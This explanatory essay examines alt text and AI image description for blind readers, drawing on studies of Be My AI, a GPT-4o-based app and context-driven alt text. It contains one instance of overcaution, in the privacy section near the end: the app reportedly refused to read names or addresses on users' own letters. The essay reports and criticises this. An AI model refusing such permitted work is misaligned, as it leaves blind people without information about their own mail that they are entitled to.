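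Two alt texts for the same bar chart show how the details a reader needs depend on the reader's purpose. The chart compares how easily people can read distorted passwords when they do and don't already know them. A staff member working alone explained the main finding, that prior knowledge helps whatever the distortion, but gave no percentages. A colleague using ChatGPT included the finding, the axes, the colors and several values, such as a rise from about 30% to 55% for one strong filter. The shorter text could be enough for a student who only has to explain the result, but a student who has to compare filters needs the numbers.

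Neither writer knew what the students had to do. The paper's authors could have explained why they included the chart, but only the lecturer who assigned the paper knows what a class should learn from it. One sentence from the lecturer might improve the alt text more than another round of prompting. Raees and colleagues mention that staff already ask faculty for help, although this is less practical for books and articles from elsewhere.

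The ratings also don't show which texts would serve those students best, because the raters were subject experts, not people who rely on alt text. They saw each paper's title and abstract but not the whole paper. Texts written with ChatGPT averaged 141 words, compared with 104 for the others, and some raters found them too long. The more confident staff were in a text they had written alone, the lower the experts tended to rate it (a correlation of −0.33, though from very few texts).

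### What authors may not know

Someone who knows why an image is on a page can still misjudge what a screen reader user needs. *A novel approach to automating context-driven alternative text generation through purposeful games* (Droutsas, 2026), the doctoral thesis behind the alt text game, compares the views of 11 people who create or evaluate web content with those of 11 visually impaired screen reader users, all interviewed between January and March 2024.

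Droutsas argues from earlier research that alt text users and creators often disagree about what makes alt text suitable in different contexts, and that existing guidelines are too ambiguous and inconsistent to settle the question. The names of the interview themes suggest considerable frustration in both groups. The users' themes include "coin flipping" and "blindfolding", the creators' include a "WCAG myth", and both groups have one called "pseudo-experts squad".

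Most of these creators knew more about accessibility than a typical web editor. Droutsas recruited through organizations such as WebAIM and the Royal National Institute of Blind People, and 10 of the 11 creators had 3 to 20 years of accessibility experience. The interviews also record what people said about alt text, not what they wrote while working on actual pages.

The thesis uses the interviews to develop recommendations for alt text and to design the game, whose prompts include the image's intent. A publishing system could likewise ask editors for a short note, separate from the alt text, on why the picture is there. A note such as "Shows readers what a typical bronze figure looks like" takes a few seconds to write. Software or a colleague could then use the note to write the description, and use it again if the page later needs a longer version or a translation. The note's usefulness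 depends on the editor's reason for including the picture, though, and an editor who added a stock photograph to fill a gap may not have one.

### What software can't infer from the page

Without such a note, software has to infer the purpose from the page. Suppose two people open the same page for a sofa, one to find out about the fabric and the other to find out whether the sofa would look too big in a small room. The software receives the same photograph and text for both, so it has no basis for giving them different descriptions.

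If a share r of readers wants the fabric, the rest want the room, and the description has space for only one of these, then the share it can serve is at most

max(r, 1 − r)

In Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel's test with a real shop page, 10 of 12 participants preferred the description that focused on the sofa. If that split held for all the shop's customers, a single description of that length could suit at most about 83% of them. A better model could get closer to that limit, but exceeding it would require a longer description or some information about the reader.

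Knowing the type of site helps software choose the more common purpose. In *Context VQA*, participants asked "who" questions 1.8 times as often about news images as about images overall, so a news site could reasonably identify people by default. But this figure describes readers in general, and a particular reader may be interested in the building behind the politicians in a photo.

Software could look for further clues in what the reader did earlier. Someone who arrived from a search for "washable sofa" probably cares about the fabric. But many visits leave no such clue, and people's interests also change while they read. A shopper may start with the fabric and, once satisfied with it, want to know about the room.

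### Asking Be My AI

A reader who can ask questions doesn't have to depend on a guess about their purpose. Be My AI, a feature of the Be My Eyes app, describes a photograph and then answers questions about it. In *Say It My Way*, a study led by University of Maryland researchers, 11 blind people used it for five set tasks in a lab and then for ten days in their daily lives. They had 418 interactions with it, 363 of them outside the lab.

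The app describes every photograph before the user can ask anything, and six of the 11 participants considered this a critical limitation. One, who was looking for her keys, already had a question when she took the picture but first had to hear "a bunch of information that I did not want". In daily use, the median interaction had 10 words from the participant and 160 from the app.

Participants stopped after the first description in only 10% of daily interactions, nearly always because it had met their goal. In about 40% they asked for more description, and in about 20% they asked the app to read particular text. These figures are the closest evidence of how often a long answer lacked the detail someone wanted, which the paper doesn't report.

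Not all of these questions point to a bad description. One woman heard that a sofa had several decorative pillows and then asked what color they were, a question the description itself had prompted. The researchers had also encouraged participants to try different ways of steering the app, which probably increased the number of follow-up questions.

The researchers classed 286 of the 363 daily interactions as short and successful, 53 as fairly short and unsuccessful, and 24 as long, with a median of 10.5 rounds and mixed results. Many failures occurred because the photograph didn't show what the participant needed, as when a woman took three pictures of a razor's box without capturing the instructions. Web readers don't have to aim a camera, so they might succeed more often.

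Some answers aren't in the picture. One participant wanted a sofa's dimensions so that she could buy a cover, but the app couldn't work them out from her photograph. On a shop's page, the dimensions are probably in the text, so a tool that answers questions needs the page as much as a tool that writes descriptions does.

Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, similarly found that users wanted to ask questions. Twenty blind and low-vision people used an app based on GPT-4o for two weeks and asked follow-up questions in 375 of 551 diary entries (68%), typically to get a less prominent detail or the exact wording of a text.

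The app's answers were less reliable than its descriptions. The first descriptions averaged 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy, but 22.2% of the responses to follow-up requests were wrong, and the app declined to answer another 10.8%. When the request involved interpreting text or graphics, 34.6% of responses contained something false, such as a medication dose of 200 mg instead of 100 mg. The accuracy scales differ, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A plausible reason for the gap is that a model can leave details it can't make out from an image out of its description, but a question may be about those details. Newer models may well make fewer of these errors.

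### Knowing what to ask

Questions help only if a reader can think of them, which is hard for someone who has heard about the gazebo but not the sculpture. One technique in *Say It My Way* reduces this problem by having users state a goal, which leaves the model to work out which facts matter. One participant first asked how many grams of protein a food contained and, after some guidance, changed the question to "I follow a low carb diet. Is this a good food for me?"

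A reader who told a model "I'm studying sculpture" would direct it to the figure on the pedestal in the park photograph, even without knowing the figure was there. Stating a purpose requires less knowledge than asking a precise question, because the reader doesn't have to know what the picture contains.

Stating a goal didn't come naturally to everyone. In daily life, one woman deciding whether to wear high heels to a concert asked the app whether the ground outside was wet. She had already decided that wetness was the thing to check, so her question gave the app no reason to mention steps or gravel. After the ten days, eight of the 11 participants favored stating goals, including two who had been reluctant in the lab. One of them found that the app kept his goal when he sent more pictures in the same conversation, which he called "a big time saver".

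Another technique in the study was to describe how an object looks, such as by telling the app that a keychain is green and round. Ten of the 11 participants liked it in the lab, but it appeared in fewer than 7% of daily interactions. The researchers think this is because people often didn't know what their things looked like. One participant couldn't describe her own keychain. A web reader who wants to ask about an unfamiliar picture knows even less about how it looks.

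*Beyond Visual Perception* reports that Be My AI could recognize users' goals but had trouble suggesting what to do next, so users needed help from other people. An earlier study, *Evaluating and Complementing Vision-to-Language Technology for People who are Blind* (Salisbury and Morris, 2018), found that the automatic captions of the time often confused listeners so badly that even a conversation with a sighted assistant didn't correct the misunderstanding. Captions are far more accurate now, but a listener who gets the wrong idea of a picture from the first description may still ask the wrong questions.

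### The cost of asking

Fixed alt text takes no effort beyond listening, but it serves one purpose, or at most a few. Questions can serve any purpose that the picture or page can answer, but each one takes time. An invented example shows how the two can work together. Suppose a short description takes 20 seconds to hear and gives 80% of readers what they need. The other 20% ask a question, which takes them another 40 seconds. The average time is

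20 + 0.2 × 40 = 28 seconds

If a longer description that covers everything takes 45 seconds, the short one with questions is quicker on average, although readers who have to ask spend 60 seconds. If half of the readers who need to ask don't realize it, the average drops to 24 seconds. A developer who measured only time would see an improvement, even though one reader in ten leaves without the information.

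Asking may also be hardest when a reader most needs a quick answer. Participants in *Say It My Way* tried to tailor the response in 46% of interactions when they were in a hurry and 54% when they weren't. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues found in their diary study that people were less willing to start a conversation in public, because bystanders could hear spoken questions.

These drawbacks are a reason to write the first description carefully even when readers can ask questions. Alt text that names the main things in the picture, including those the page doesn't discuss, such as the gazebo behind the sculpture, gives readers something to ask about.

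### Profiles and privacy

Readers could avoid repeating themselves if the software remembered what they like. Be My AI didn't remember preferences between conversations, and several participants in *Say It My Way* wanted it to. One man, who had lost his sight later in life, wanted to know the exact shade of his clothes because "there must be dozens of shades of blue", while a woman blind from birth wanted only broad categories such as black or red. Another participant regularly asked about color and marbling when she photographed meat, and hoped a future system would remember this.

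A profile can store preferences like these, but it can't show a reader's purpose at a given moment. The man who wanted exact shades also wanted a button for when he was in a hurry, which would make the app just tell him that his clothes had no stains and he was ready to go. Another participant expected to have to adjust the system for different situations even after it had learned his preferences. In their diary study, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues recommend that apps find out the user's goal and offer settings for different types of task. One person could then get exact colors when shopping and brief answers when leaving home.

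Every clue to a reader's purpose is also information about the reader. A request for low-carb food reveals something about a person's diet and perhaps their health. The photographs in *Say It My Way* contained a lot of personal information. Participants asked the researchers to leave ten interactions out of the public dataset, and the researchers removed identifying details from 43 images or texts in the rest.

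A shop's web page may include a customer's name, address and past orders, which the reader may not notice and which don't help to describe a sofa. If a service stores such pages together with the reader's questions and profile, it has a record of what that person reads, buys and worries about. Sighted visitors can find out what a picture shows without creating this record.

AFB's *The AI Quagmire* reports that participants clearly preferred to deal with a human when privacy was at stake. AFB surveyed 1,735 US adults, 1,070 of them with disabilities, between July and October 2025. The finding is about AI in general, not image descriptions. Asking a person to describe a picture also reduces privacy, because that person sees it.

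Software that refuses to handle sensitive material isn't a good solution either. In the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, the app refused to read names or addresses on letters for some participants but read out salary details and medical labels for others. Refusing protects nobody when a blind person is opening their own mail, because they need to know what it contains.

A tool could instead send only the image, its caption, the nearest heading and the adjacent paragraph, which will often be enough to show why the image is on the page. The reader's profile could stay on their device, which would add only the relevant instruction to a request, such as "name exact shades". The tool would sometimes miss an explanation elsewhere on the page, and it could then ask the reader's permission to send more.
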